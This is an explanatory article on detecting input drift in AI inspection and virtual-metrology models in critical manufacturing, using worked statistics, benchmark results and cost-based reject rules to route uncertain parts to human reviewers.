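# Stricter checks and human review when AI meets unfamiliar inputs in critical manufacturing

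## The fallback and the factory decisions it protects

Many factories use trained models, which are programs fitted to past examples, to accept or reject parts, estimate measurements, release batches and adjust machines. Engineers test a model on sample images or sensor records before relying on it, but the results hold only for similar inputs. Inputs can change when a tool wears or the plant switches suppliers. An unfamiliar input is an image, spectrum or sensor record unlike those used in training and testing. Drift is a lasting change in the inputs or in how they relate to the right answer. When monitoring shows drift, a common fallback is to require stronger evidence before accepting an automatic decision and to send the remaining cases to a qualified person. The idea predates current models. *An Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Defect Detection in Casting Products* (2021)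 proposed a model for inspecting castings that reports its uncertainty when an image is unlike those it was trained on.

### A brake-casting line

A hypothetical plant makes 1,200 brake castings an hour. A camera photographs each casting, and a model accepts it, rejects it or holds it for a person. About 1% of the castings are defective, or 12 in a typical hour, mostly with pores or cracks that break the surface. The model holds 2%, or 24 castings an hour, for a single reviewer who needs a minute for each. She could review at most 60 an hour, which is 5% of output.

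Then the plant switches to a new alloy supplier, and the castings come out brighter and with a coarser grain, unlike any in the training images. Some sound castings now look pitted, and the texture hides some real pores. The monitoring software raises a flag, and the shift manager has to decide how to respond.

She can carry on, which is the right choice if the new surface doesn't affect the model's accuracy, but in the first hour nobody knows whether it does. She can tighten the checks, leaving the model in charge but requiring more before it accepts a casting. She can also ask people to review castings, but reviewing every casting at a minute each would take 20 reviewers, and she has one.

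Or she can stop the line. NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026) reports that, according to a vice president at GE Appliances, halting one assembly line can cost the company $300 to $500 a minute, or $18,000 to $30,000 an hour. At the company's plant in LaFayette, Georgia, the system stops part of the line when a camera detects a fault such as the wrong gasket on an oven, and it plays loud music until someone comes. A worker can fix a wrong gasket on the spot, but a line stopped because of a new alloy might stay down until engineers have retested the model.

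So the usual answer is both to tighten the test and to send the reviewer whatever fails it. On this line, that works as long as she can check the extra castings in her 36 spare minutes.

### Which factories count as critical

Critical manufacturing here means production in which a bad unit or a stopped line can injure people or interrupt essential supplies. The US government's definition is narrower. *Critical Manufacturing Sector*, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists four core industries: primary metals, machinery, electrical equipment and transportation equipment. CISA singles them out because other sectors depend on them, and its *Critical Manufacturing Sector Landscape* warns that a failure could set off cascading disruptions in multiple regions. Semiconductors and medicines are not on the list, but they fit the wider definition because a chip shortage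 can idle a car plant and a contaminated vial can injure a patient. Much of the best-documented work on drifting models comes from those two industries.

### How long a person has

The fallback assumes that somebody can step in before a decision takes effect. Whether that is true depends on the kind of decision.

Sorting parts is the fastest of these decisions. The brake line allows three seconds per casting. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that inspects strips of plastic medicine vials, with 500 milliseconds between image acquisitions. Nobody can judge a vial that quickly, but the machine can set doubtful units aside, so the reviewer's real deadline is when the holding area fills up. If the brake plant's fallback holds 10% of output, 120 castings arrive for review each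 hour. The reviewer clears 60 of them, so a rack with room for 300 fills in five hours.

Measuring the thickness of a film or the depth of an etched groove on a silicon wafer is slow and expensive, so chip makers typically measure only a sample of wafers. They can estimate the value for the others from the machine's sensor signals, which is called virtual metrology. A person can intervene until the plant acts on the estimate, for instance by passing the wafer on or setting up the machine for the next one. The true measurement may arrive too late to help with that, after the plant has processed several more wafers. *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers* (2015) examines this kind of delay, in which a controller that adjusts the process after each run has to use results that are one or more runs old.

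A model that kept learning might make the fallback unnecessary. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, tried something close to this on two data sets from real semiconductor production, where sensor readings drifted upwards over time and the true values rose from month to month. They kept a main model fixed and added two small correctors that update after every wafer. On data held back until the end, their method beat the strongest competitor by 6.1% on one set and 10.1% on the other, averaged over three error measures. But in their test the true value became available after every prediction. A plant that measures only a sample of its wafers would give the correctors much less to learn from, and could not quickly tell whether they had gone wrong between measurements.

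Batch release is slower, and a medicine maker usually has hours or days to decide because the finished batch stays in a warehouse until someone signs for it. This decision is the best suited to human review, but it is also the one where a single mistake does the most damage, since one signature can release many thousands of doses.

When a model controls a process, there may be no time for human review. If it changes a furnace temperature, there is no unit to set aside, and the change affects everything made afterward. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance written with agencies from several other countries, warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. People therefore have to act beforehand, for example by limiting how far the model may move a setting without a signature. A controller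 can also act on a model's estimates. If its feedback comes from virtual metrology, a drifting estimate leads to a wrong setting on the next wafer, and the controller keeps correcting an error that doesn't exist.

### Counting errors on the brake line

An ordinary hour before the change of supplier might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| | Accepted automatically | Rejected automatically | Held for the reviewer | Total |
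|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good castings | 1,162 | 6 | 20 | 1,188 |
| Defective castings | 1 | 7 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 1,163 | 13 | 24 | 1,200 |

Automatic coverage is the share of units decided without a person, here 1,176 out of 1,200, or 98%. The one defective casting that the model accepted is an escape, and the six good ones it rejected are false rejects. For now, the example assumes that the reviewer judges all 24 of her castings correctly. One escape an hour would be far too many for the last check before a car leaves the factory, so the example also assumes that the camera is one of several stations.

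That escape gives two very different rates. The model missed 1 of 12 defective castings, about 8%, and 1 of the 1,163 accepted castings is defective, less than 0.1%. The second rate depends heavily on how many castings were defective to begin with. If the new alloy doubled the number of defective castings and the model still caught the same share of them, the miss rate would stay at about 8%, but the defect rate among accepted castings would roughly double.

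The two errors also have different consequences. Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026), who inspected the print on electric shavers, note in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* that a false reject wastes a good product, while a false accept may let a defect travel further down the line. The difference is much greater for brakes, so a plant in doubt will normally tolerate more false rejects to avoid letting a defective part through.

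Whether a casting goes to the reviewer usually depends on the confidence score, a number that the model attaches to its answer and that people often read as the probability that the answer is right. The plant picks a confidence cut-off and does not act automatically on anything below it. A higher cut-off means lower coverage and a longer queue. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a prototype for classifying surface defects, used a cut-off of 0.90 and also required the top answer to beat the runner-up by at least 0.10. Of 270 test samples, 237 fell below the cut-off and went to human review, which left automatic coverage at 12%.

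The 237 samples included both of the model's mistakes, but picking 237 of the 270 samples at random would also have caught both about 77% of the time. The developers chose the cut-off during prototyping without a systematic search, so a tuned one might do much better. At the prototype's rate, though, the brake line would hold 1,053 castings an hour and need nearly 18 reviewers.

A cut-off also doesn't catch mistakes that come with a high score. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues point out that a model trained on few samples may confidently give a familiar label to a new kind of defect. In their preliminary trial, on a two-class task with 16 test images, one classifier's estimated uncertainty from lack of knowledge was zero, even though it had been trained on only 10 real images per class plus synthetic ones. They attributed the zero to the estimation method and the tiny test set, not to the model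 having nothing left to learn. On the brake line, the casting to worry about is one with a pore that can't be seen against the bright new surface, which the model labels "good" with a score of 0.99.

### Three things that "tightening" can mean

A validation threshold is any limit that a result must meet before the plant accepts it. People use "tighten the threshold" to mean at least three different actions. The brake plant could raise the minimum confidence score at which it accepts the model's answer from 0.90 to 0.97. It could lower the maximum permitted pore size in a casting from 0.5 to 0.3 millimetres. Or it could X-ray one casting in 20 as a second check, instead of one in 200.

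The first two are easy to confuse because both can be numbers in the same settings file. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) describes a station that keeps them separate. The station photographs a rotating cylindrical component from 18 angles, and a model marks possible defects. Separate written rules about size, region, type and number then determine which marks count towards rejection. Engineers can make those rules stricter without retraining the model, and can trace afterwards which rule a component failed. But the rules act only on what the model has marked, so a stricter pore limit has no effect if the model no longer detects pores on the new alloy.

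More inspection avoids that problem, provided the second inspection doesn't miss the same things as the camera. But a high-resolution CT scan, which produces a three-dimensional X-ray image, takes 20 to 60 minutes for a cast part in a testing laboratory, according to ASM International (2025). At that speed, one scanner could check between one and three of the 1,200 brake castings made in an hour. A lower-resolution scanner on the production line takes only seconds, but its images are noisy and need AI to interpret them. The plant would then be using one trained model to check another, and would have to determine whether the new alloy is unfamiliar to the second model too.

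### A case where people confirm every finding

Sandia National Laboratories, which makes ceramic components for US nuclear weapons, has been building an AI inspection system in which staff make the final decision. Under the plan described in Sandia's *AI’s eyes to help with component inspections*, new imaging equipment scans ceramic billets, the starting pieces, so that staff can discard a bad one before paying to machine it. Finished components get a similar digital inspection instead of a manual one under a microscope. Sandia scheduled the start for early fall 2026.

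*Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections* (Buntz, 2026) describes the workflow. Optical images show the surface, and acoustic images show cracks and voids deeper in the material. The software divides each image into small patches, compares them with patterns learned from Sandia's own data and gives unusual patches a high anomaly score. An operator then sees the raw image and the marked-up version side by side, with the highest scores first, and can confirm the finding, override it or add a label such as "crack". Those labels become training data for later models. If neither the software nor the operator can identify a mark, the part leaves the line for manual examination or engineering review.

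By the brake line's measure, Sandia's automatic coverage is zero. Sandia can accept that because its old manual inspection took up to an hour per part and it has no three-second limit to meet. It aims to cut inspection time to minutes and to flag more than 99% of defects, a target for which Buntz gives no measured result. Rare defects are the main difficulty, since some appear in one part per thousand or fewer. The team has made test cases by hitting parts with a hammer or marking them.

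Sorting by score especially speeds up rejections. An operator who finds a real crack at the top of the list can reject the part at once. To accept a part safely, she still has to check the low-scoring areas, because an unfamiliar kind of defect may be there. Sandia's lead engineer on the project, Jesse Adamczyk, says the operator will catch any defect the AI misses. That will be true only if operators keep studying the raw images even after the marked-up ones have been right for months.

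## What makes an input unfamiliar, and how drift is flagged

At Sandia, an operator decides whether an unusual patch is a crack or a harmless mark. The reviewer on the brake line sees only 2% of castings, so nobody makes that judgment for most of them. Monitoring on such a line has to treat unfamiliarity, defects and low confidence scores separately, because each can occur without the others.

### Four cases on the brake line

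A sound casting with a harmless new finish produces an unfamiliar image, but the right answer is still "good". One such casting in a week, perhaps caused by a stray ingot in the furnace, is just an odd unit, but if every casting looks like that from Tuesday onwards, the inputs have drifted.

The reverse case is a new defect that looks normal. Suppose a heat-treatment fault leaves castings brittle without changing their surface. The model will probably give them a high score because their images are familiar. A single brittle casting is an isolated defect that the camera can't detect. If the fault persists, images that used to indicate good castings will often show defective ones. Statisticians call this change concept drift. Some defects of this sort are visible in principle. The machine-vision company MVTec publishes a set of 3,644 inspection images that includes "logical" anomalies, such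 as a permitted object in the wrong place or a missing required one. Every patch of such an image may look ordinary, so software that compares patches one at a time can miss the fault.

A dirty lens makes the castings look different without changing them, so the right answer for each casting stays the same, but the image may not contain enough detail to reach it. A drop of coolant that dries in seconds spoils only a few images, whereas a film of oil spoils every image until someone wipes it off, so only the oil counts as drift. *RobustDefect-LLM* tested something similar by artificially degrading images of steel defects. Accuracy fell from 99.26% to 87.78% with mild degradation and below 40% with stronger degradation.

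The last case is a higher rate of a known defect, such as when a worn die produces twice as many ordinary surface pores. Each image still looks familiar, so the change shows only over many castings. The right answer for any particular casting is the same as before, but a borderline image is now more likely to show a defective one. If such an image used to have a 10% chance of showing a defective casting, doubling the defect rate from 1% to 2% raises that chance to about 18%, but a model fitted at the old rate will still output 10%.

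A model's confidence score is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. *Beyond CLIP* (Megahed and Chen, 2026) describes earlier tests of CLIP, a general model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. With ten reference images per class, CLIP classified metal pan surfaces with 91% accuracy, yet across the manufacturing tasks its defect probabilities clustered near 0.5 for both good and defective items. A plant that treated low scores as a sign of unfamiliar inputs would hold almost every familiar pan. Unfamiliar images can also receive high scores, which is more dangerous.

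Drift also differs in its timing. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review, distinguishes sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. On the brake line, switching suppliers all at once would cause sudden drift. If the plant used up its old alloy while the new one arrived, the share of new-looking castings would rise gradually. An ageing lamp dims in small increments, and low winter sun through a window recurs every year. A plant can prepare for recurring drift by keeping reference images from the last time, but incremental drift may be harder to notice because each day can look the same as the day before.

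### T-squared and Q: how unusual is one input?

Two standard statistics measure how far a single set of readings is from normal production. Both use principal component analysis, which finds patterns in how readings vary together.

An engineer first collects readings from a period when the model performed well. She subtracts each reading's average and divides by its standard deviation (its usual spread), so that all readings are on the same scale. The analysis then gives a list of patterns and the variance of each, written λ. She keeps the few patterns that account for most of the variation. For a new input, the software calculates how strongly each kept pattern is present, written t, and uses those values to reconstruct the readings. With m kept patterns and p readings, the statistics are:

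T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₘ²/λₘ

Q = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₚ − x̂ₚ)²

Here x is an actual reading and x̂ is its reconstruction. Hotelling's T² is large when an input shows a known pattern to an unusual degree. Q, the squared residual between x and x̂, is large when the readings combine in a way the kept patterns can't explain.

Suppose the brake line's software records two numbers per casting, the brightness of the left and right halves of the image. In normal production they have a correlation of 0.8, since a casting that is bright on one side is usually bright on the other. The main pattern, in which both sides are brighter or darker than usual together, has a variance of 1.8. The other pattern, in which one side is brighter and the other darker, has a variance of only 0.2, and the engineer leaves it out.

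| Casting | Left, right (in standard deviations) | T² | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0, 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.02 |
| New, brighter alloy | 3.0, 3.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Smear on the right of the lens | 0.5, −2.0 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 99% limit | | 6.6 | 1.3 |

For the new alloy, t is (3 + 3)/√2, or 4.24, and its square divided by 1.8 gives a T² of 10. Q is zero because both sides rose by the same amount, which fits the pattern exactly. For the smeared lens, the estimate from the pattern for both sides is the average of the two readings, −0.75. Each reading differs from that by 1.25, so Q, the sum of the squared differences, is 3.1. Neither reading is more than two standard deviations from normal, so separate limits at three standard deviations would not have flagged either one.

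The limits in the table assume normally distributed readings and a large reference sample. Even when both assumptions hold, 1% of ordinary castings exceed each limit, which is about 12 an hour for T² and about 12 for Q. A single high value is therefore weak evidence of anything unusual. Neither statistic measures whether a casting is sound. The bright alloy gets a T² of 10 whether or not it contains hidden pores, and a brittle casting of ordinary brightness gets a low value on both statistics.

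### Distances in a neural network's features

Two brightness readings are far too few for real inspection, but raw images are hard to compare because they may have millions of pixels, most of which change when a casting moves slightly under the camera. Engineers therefore often compare features, which are numbers that a neural network computes from an image or from each small patch of it. One common measure of how unfamiliar an input is is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the usual spread of each feature and for features that rise and fall together. Its square is the same as T² with every pattern kept. Another measure is the distance between a patch's features and those of the most similar patch in a stored set of reference images.

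Weatherly and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, built a nearest-neighbour detector called DINOSaur. It uses an unmodified pretrained network with 21 million parameters and stores reference features separately for each position in the image. An image's score is the highest score among its patches. For measures that need a cut-off, Weatherly and Lin set it at the 97.5th percentile of the scores on the training images. If the brake plant did the same and its good castings scored like the training images, about 30 castings an hour would exceed the cut-off even without drift, which is more than the 24 that the model holds in an ordinary hour.

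A large distance shows only that the network's features differ, so a coarser grain and a crack can produce the same score. A small distance doesn't prove that an input is safe, because a tiny defect may barely change the features. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, retested a detector that flags whatever it can't reconstruct from an image's normal patterns. They set a threshold two standard deviations above the average score of normal images. Only 63.6% of the 250 images with the smallest defects in MVTec AD, a widely used collection of industrial images, exceeded it.

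If some of the reference images contain defects, similar defects will later look close to normal. Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, checked for this on reflective metal parts at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They ran 19 detectors over the supposedly good training images and sent any image flagged by six or more to experts for review. The Mahalanobis distance also needs a lot of reference data. With 384 features, a common number, there are 73,920 variances and covariances to estimate, and a few hundred images are too few to estimate them reliably without further assumptions.

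Features take up less storage than images. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025) estimates that 500 inspection stations, each taking one 20-megapixel image a minute over two shifts, would produce roughly 275 terabytes a month. A plant that can't store that many images can store the features instead, and use them after a flag to estimate when the change began and how far back to re-examine accepted product.

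### Adding up small deviations with a CUSUM chart

Flagging drift requires evidence that deviations persist. The simplest control chart, the Shewhart chart, checks each point separately and signals when one lies more than three standard deviations from the average. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up smaller deviations and signals when the total is too large to attribute to chance.

Suppose the brake line's software averages the brightness of the last 100 castings every five minutes. From a stable reference period, an engineer works out the mean and standard deviation of those averages. The software expresses each new average as z, the number of standard deviations above or below the mean, and updates two running totals:

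Upper sum = max(0, previous upper sum + z − k)

Lower sum = max(0, previous lower sum − z − k)

The allowance k is a small amount that the software subtracts each time so ordinary variation doesn't add up. The chart signals when either sum exceeds a limit h. In the following example, k is 0.5, and a technician fits a slightly brighter lamp just before sample 3.

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
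|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.3 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Upper sum | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

No sample is even two standard deviations from the mean, so a Shewhart chart gives no signal. The CUSUM chart's upper sum passes 4 at the sixth sample after the change and 5 at the eighth. A CUSUM chart is most useful for small changes like this. The new alloy made each casting three standard deviations brighter. That would move the average brightness of 100 castings by as much as 30 of the average's own standard deviations, and almost any chart would flag it at once.

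The allowance, k, sets the size of shift that the chart detects fastest. In the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting k to half the shift that matters. No other chart with the same average interval between false alarms detects a shift of that size sooner. An allowance of 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation (one sigma). Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but slows detection. For a limit of 5, the software maker SigmaXL calculates an average of 465.44 samples between false alarms and 10.38 samples to signal a one-sigma shift. Standard tables give 168 and 8.4 for a limit of 4. The table converts these figures to time, assuming one sample every five minutes, and its last row uses a standard approximation.

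| Limit | Between false alarms, one chart | Between false alarms, 50 independent charts | Time to flag a one-sigma shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 hours | 17 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 5 | 39 hours | 47 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 9 | 90 days | 43 hours | 92 minutes |

A limit of 5 gives few false alarms on one chart, but 50 such charts, one for each of 50 features or sensors, give about ten in an eight-hour work shift, and staff have to look into each of them. A real one-sigma shift takes 52 minutes to flag, longer than the 47 minutes between false alarms. Raising the limit to 9 brings the false alarms on all 50 charts back down to about one in 43 hours, but it delays detection by another 40 minutes, during which the line makes 800 castings.

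These intervals are averages, and individual ones vary widely. Even a single chart with a limit of 5 has nearly a one-in-five chance of a false alarm in any eight-hour work shift. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives 370 samples between false alarms for a Shewhart chart, somewhat worse than the CUSUM's 465. A Shewhart chart also needs about 44 samples, or more than three and a half hours, to flag a one-sigma shift.

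An engineer who expects a shift can give the chart a head start by setting both sums to half the limit instead of zero. In SigmaXL's calculation, this cuts the average delay from 10.38 samples to 6.35, while the interval between false alarms drops only from 465 samples to 430. The gain applies only if the shift is already present when the chart starts, so a head start suits the period just after a planned change, such as the first hour after maintenance.

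These figures hold only if the engineer knows the true mean and standard deviation and successive samples are independent. Factory samples often aren't independent. If the workshop warms up every afternoon, several readings in a row will be high for the same reason, and false alarms will come sooner than the table shows. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) calls fixed thresholds unviable for such data. Its method compares the latest change with the range of changes seen in normal operation. However, an adaptive limit, which keeps adjusting to recent data, can also adjust to a slow drift. A plant using one would be wise to also compare new data with the original test data, which doesn't change.

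The 50 charts are rarely independent either. Features from one camera will often alarm together, so there will be fewer separate incidents than the table suggests. Charting T² and Q for the whole set leaves only two charts to watch, but a small shift in one feature can then be missed among the other 49.

### Monitoring inputs, outputs and verified errors

A plant can apply a CUSUM chart to the inputs, to the model's outputs or to errors that a later check has confirmed, and the four cases look different on each chart.

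| | Inputs | Outputs | Verified errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless new finish | Flag soon | Flag only if rejections, holds or scores change | No flag if accuracy holds |
| New defect that looks normal | No flag | No flag | Flag once enough escapes turn up |
| Dirty lens | Flag soon | Often a flag | Late flag, if accuracy falls |
| Higher rate of a known defect | Slow flag | Fairly quick flag | Late flag, as escapes rise |

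Input monitoring covers every casting immediately and doesn't require knowing the right answers. But it can't show whether the model's accuracy has changed, so it flags a harmless change in finish as readily as a harmful one. It is also slow to detect changes that affect only a few castings. Suppose a pore shifts some image feature by three standard deviations and the defect rate rises from 1% to 2%. The average of 100 castings then moves by only 0.3 of its own standard deviation. A chart with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5 would take about 100 such samples, or more than eight hours, to flag that shift.

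The outputs react faster here. In an ordinary hour the model automatically rejects 13 castings, seven of them defective. If the number of defective castings doubles and the model still rejects the same share of them, it will reject 20 castings an hour. A CUSUM chart on hourly counts would flag this shift, which is about two standard deviations, after roughly four hours. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) recommends this kind of check for a carpet plant, where new yarn lots and dye batches keep changing what normal carpet looks like. It calls a sudden change in the share of carpet that the model flags "a signal worth investigating".

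Output counts can stay the same while the model makes more errors, because the errors can cancel out. If the new alloy makes the model reject five more good castings an hour and miss five more bad ones, it still rejects 13 an hour. Counting rejections by defect type, or charting the scores as well, makes the change more likely to be noticed.

Verified errors are the only direct evidence about accuracy, and usually the slowest to arrive. The brake plant normally X-rays one casting in 200. If there is one escape an hour and the X-ray misses nothing, the plant finds one escape every 200 hours, or about eight days of continuous production. If escapes double, it finds one every 100 hours, and telling the two rates apart would take weeks. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* notes more generally that prediction error may rise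 only after the data have changed, so a detector that relies on errors responds late, especially when the drift is gradual.

The reviewer's decisions arrive within minutes, but they don't fill this gap because she sees only the castings that the model has held. Her corrections can't reveal errors among the castings it accepted with a high score. Checking even a small random sample of accepted castings would provide some information about them.

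Drift is easier to detect in virtual metrology, because every wafer the plant measures gives a numerical error, the difference between the measurement and the estimate. A CUSUM chart of those errors can detect a change in how sensor readings relate to film thickness even if the readings look normal. But if the plant measures one wafer in 25, collecting ten errors takes 250 wafers, which can delay detection.

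### Tests on industrial images

Published tests of novelty detection mostly measure whether software trained only on images of good parts can find defects. This differs from flagging drift because the tests seldom measure how soon a monitor detects a change in conditions. They also show how much a change in lighting or camera position can worsen an inspection model's performance.

The older MVTec AD images have become too easy for this purpose. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with more than 8,000 images of eight harder products and materials. The images include transparent and overlapping objects and extremely small defects, and some test images have lighting that doesn't appear in the training images. At release, the best methods averaged below 60% on AU-PRO, a measure of how well software marks the defective areas.

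The organisers of a 2025 competition isolated the effect of lighting by testing each entry twice on the same scenes, once under the training light and once under a random mix of familiar and new lighting (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025, *From Benchmarks to Reality*). The score combines the share of marked pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that the software marked, and a perfect score is 100.

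| Method | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSFlow (earlier method) | 21.8 | 9.0 | 59% |
| EfficientAD (earlier method) | 15.4 | 8.0 | 48% |
| RD (earlier method) | 18.1 | 16.7 | 8% |
| ISVL (winner) | 53.8 | 51.4 | 4% |

MSFlow was the best of the earlier methods under regular lighting but lost the most when the lighting changed, so a plant that chose its model on clean test images might have chosen the least stable one. A small relative loss can also reflect a low starting score. PatchCore, another earlier method, lost only 8%, but that was a fall from 3.7 to 3.4. The winner was more accurate and far more stable. Many entrants had trained on images altered to imitate different lighting, and all of the leading entries used large images with strong pretrained networks. None reported its running time or memory use, so it isn't clear that any of them could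 inspect a casting every three seconds.

Lighting is only part of the difficulty. Liang and Osorio Rivera trained INP-Former on the new images with its usual settings and measured AUROC, the chance that a random defective item gets a higher score than a random good one, where 50 is guessing. INP-Former scored 99.7 on MVTec AD and 63.4 on MVTec AD 2. It scored only 68.2 on the new images under regular lighting, so most of the drop comes from harder products and smaller defects. Underexposure lowered the score by another 4.0 points, and overexposure raised it by 1.1. These results come from a single training run, with only 4 to 12 good images per product in each lighting condition, so the small differences could be noise.

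AUROC can also miss a failure that a factory would notice first. If dim light raised the scores of all castings equally, their ranking and the AUROC wouldn't change, but a fixed cut-off would reject many more good castings. Lighting may have had such an effect here. For the lighting conditions that covered all eight products, AUROC ranged from 64.2 to 69.3 within a single condition but was 63.4 when the conditions were pooled. That would happen if lighting changed the scores of good parts as well.

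Entirely new products are even harder. Liang and Osorio Rivera tested a version of the detector trained on a different industrial collection. Without any changes, it scored 69 on MVTec AD and 51 on VisA, another standard set. Retraining about 5% of the model on good images of the new products raised those scores to 98 and 94. The brake plant might also recover quickly from the new alloy if it can first collect castings it knows are sound.

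Results on real production parts are less consistent. Szklarzewski and colleagues sorted their metal-part images into three colour profiles and trained each of the 19 detectors separately on each profile. On an F1 score averaged over good and defective parts, where 1 is perfect, CFlow scored 0.86 on the first profile, 0.17 on the second and 0.72 on the third. PatchCore scored 0.82, 0.50 and 0.82. This wasn't a test of drift, because each detector was trained and tested on the same profile. The results do suggest that retraining after a change in appearance doesn't guarantee the old performance. However, each profile had only 49 to 58 test images, of which 10 to 21 showed defects, so a few images can change the scores substantially.

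Weatherly and Lin tested gradual change by altering images of magnetic tiles in ten increasingly severe steps. One series changed the colour and brightness, another blurred the images, and a third rotated and distorted them as a misaligned camera might. At each step the detectors could learn from new images of good tiles. DINOSaur did best with changes in colour and blur, and it ran in under a tenth of a second per image on a small industrial computer. When the images were rotated and distorted, every method fell to chance level, including those designed to keep learning. A knocked camera bracket on the brake line could therefore do more harm than the new alloy, and updating the model might not help until someone straightens the bracket.

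Artificial distortion only approximates what happens on a production line. *ISP-AD*, which presents a collection of screen-printing images from a factory floor, argues that most public collections favour ideal imaging conditions and so overstate how well the methods would work in practice. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for inspection models that keep learning, states that its test sequences omit changes of inspection hardware, evolving quality standards and long-term drift in the labels. New hardware would show up in the inputs, but a customer's stricter pore limit would not, because the castings and their images stay the same while some of the right answers change from "good" to "defective".

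## Raising the confidence needed for an automatic decision

When a drift flag goes up on the brake line, the confidence cut-off is the quickest thing for the shift manager to change, because it is a single number in a settings file. Choosing the new number takes more thought, because it depends on what an error costs, what a review costs and how often an answer with a given score is correct. Drift can change how often those answers are correct without changing their scores.

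### Chow's rule

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow described the best rule for a machine that can either classify an item or decline to (the EU's draft Annex 22 for medicine makers has a similar "undecided" result). Suppose a wrong automatic decision costs the brake plant 100, in any unit, and a review costs 2. If the model's answer for a casting has a probability p of being right, then on average:

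Cost of deciding automatically = 100 × (1 − p)

Cost of review = 2

The automatic decision costs less than a review when 100 × (1 − p) is less than 2, that is, when p is above 0.98. In general, the cut-off is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error. This assumes the reviewer is always right. If she got 1% of the held castings wrong, the expected cost of a review would be 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 3, and the cut-off would fall to 0.97.

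*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the cut-off p lies. A casting with a p of 0.985 and one with a p of 0.9999 get the same treatment, so the model's probabilities need to be accurate only near the cut-off.

It is often hard to weigh a review, which takes a minute of someone's time, against a missed defect, which may injure a driver. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) analyses two ways to avoid this comparison. A plant can fix the error rate it will tolerate among automatic decisions and automate as many as that allows, or it can fix the share it has to automate and make the error rate as low as possible. The paper proves that both lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's rule, which is to hold an item when its risk of error exceeds some limit,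 though the limit differs. The second approach fits the brake plant, because its one reviewer can check 5% of output and the limit has to be set so that only the riskiest 5% is held. The share she checks stays at 5% even if drift makes every casting riskier.

### Separate cut-offs for escapes and false rejects

A single error cost of 100 doesn't suit brakes, where an escape is far worse than a false reject. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) sets out the version of Chow's rule for unequal costs, with two cut-offs. Each cut-off comes from dividing the cost of a review by the cost of the corresponding error.

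Suppose accepting a defective casting (an escape) costs 1,000, rejecting a good one (a false reject) costs 20, and a review costs 2. The model should accept a casting only if its chance of being defective is below 2/1,000, which requires a score for "good" above 0.998. It should reject a casting only if its chance of being good is below 2/20, which requires a score for "defective" above 0.90. All other castings go to the reviewer. A shift manager who raises both cut-offs equally after a flag will therefore spend much of the reviewer's time preventing false rejects, which cost far less than escapes.

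With these costs, review is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 19.6, the point where the two cut-offs meet. Above that, it is cheaper to scrap every doubtful casting than to have someone look at it. A long queue can raise the cost of a review towards that point even if the reviewer's wages don't change, because each casting she examines delays the others.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* gives another reason for using separate cut-offs. It shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a cut-off for each class, which did better on remote-sensing images. Drift could easily distort the scores for "good" more than those for "defective". Finding the better cut-offs still requires examples with known answers.

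### When a score of 0.98 means 90%

Chow's p is the true probability that the answer is right, but the plant has only the model's score. A model is calibrated if the two agree, so that about 98% of answers with a score of 0.98 are correct.

Now suppose that, for the new alloy, only 90% of the answers with a score of 0.98 are correct. An automatic decision on such a casting has an expected cost of 100 × 0.10 = 10, five times the cost of a review. On 100 of these castings, the plant saves 200 on reviews but pays 1,000 for errors. Under Chow's rule, all of them should go to the reviewer, but the software still applies the old cut-off to the scores, so it decides them automatically.

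Raising the cut-off can fix this if the plant knows how far to raise it. A score of 0.98 corresponds to odds of 49 to 1 that the answer is right, but the true odds are now 9 to 1, about 5.4 times lower. If drift had lowered the odds by that factor at every score, the plant would have to raise the cut-off to about 0.996, which corresponds to odds of 267 to 1, to get true odds of 49 to 1. But the plant can't work out the factor without checking answers on the new castings, and the factor may differ from one score to the next.

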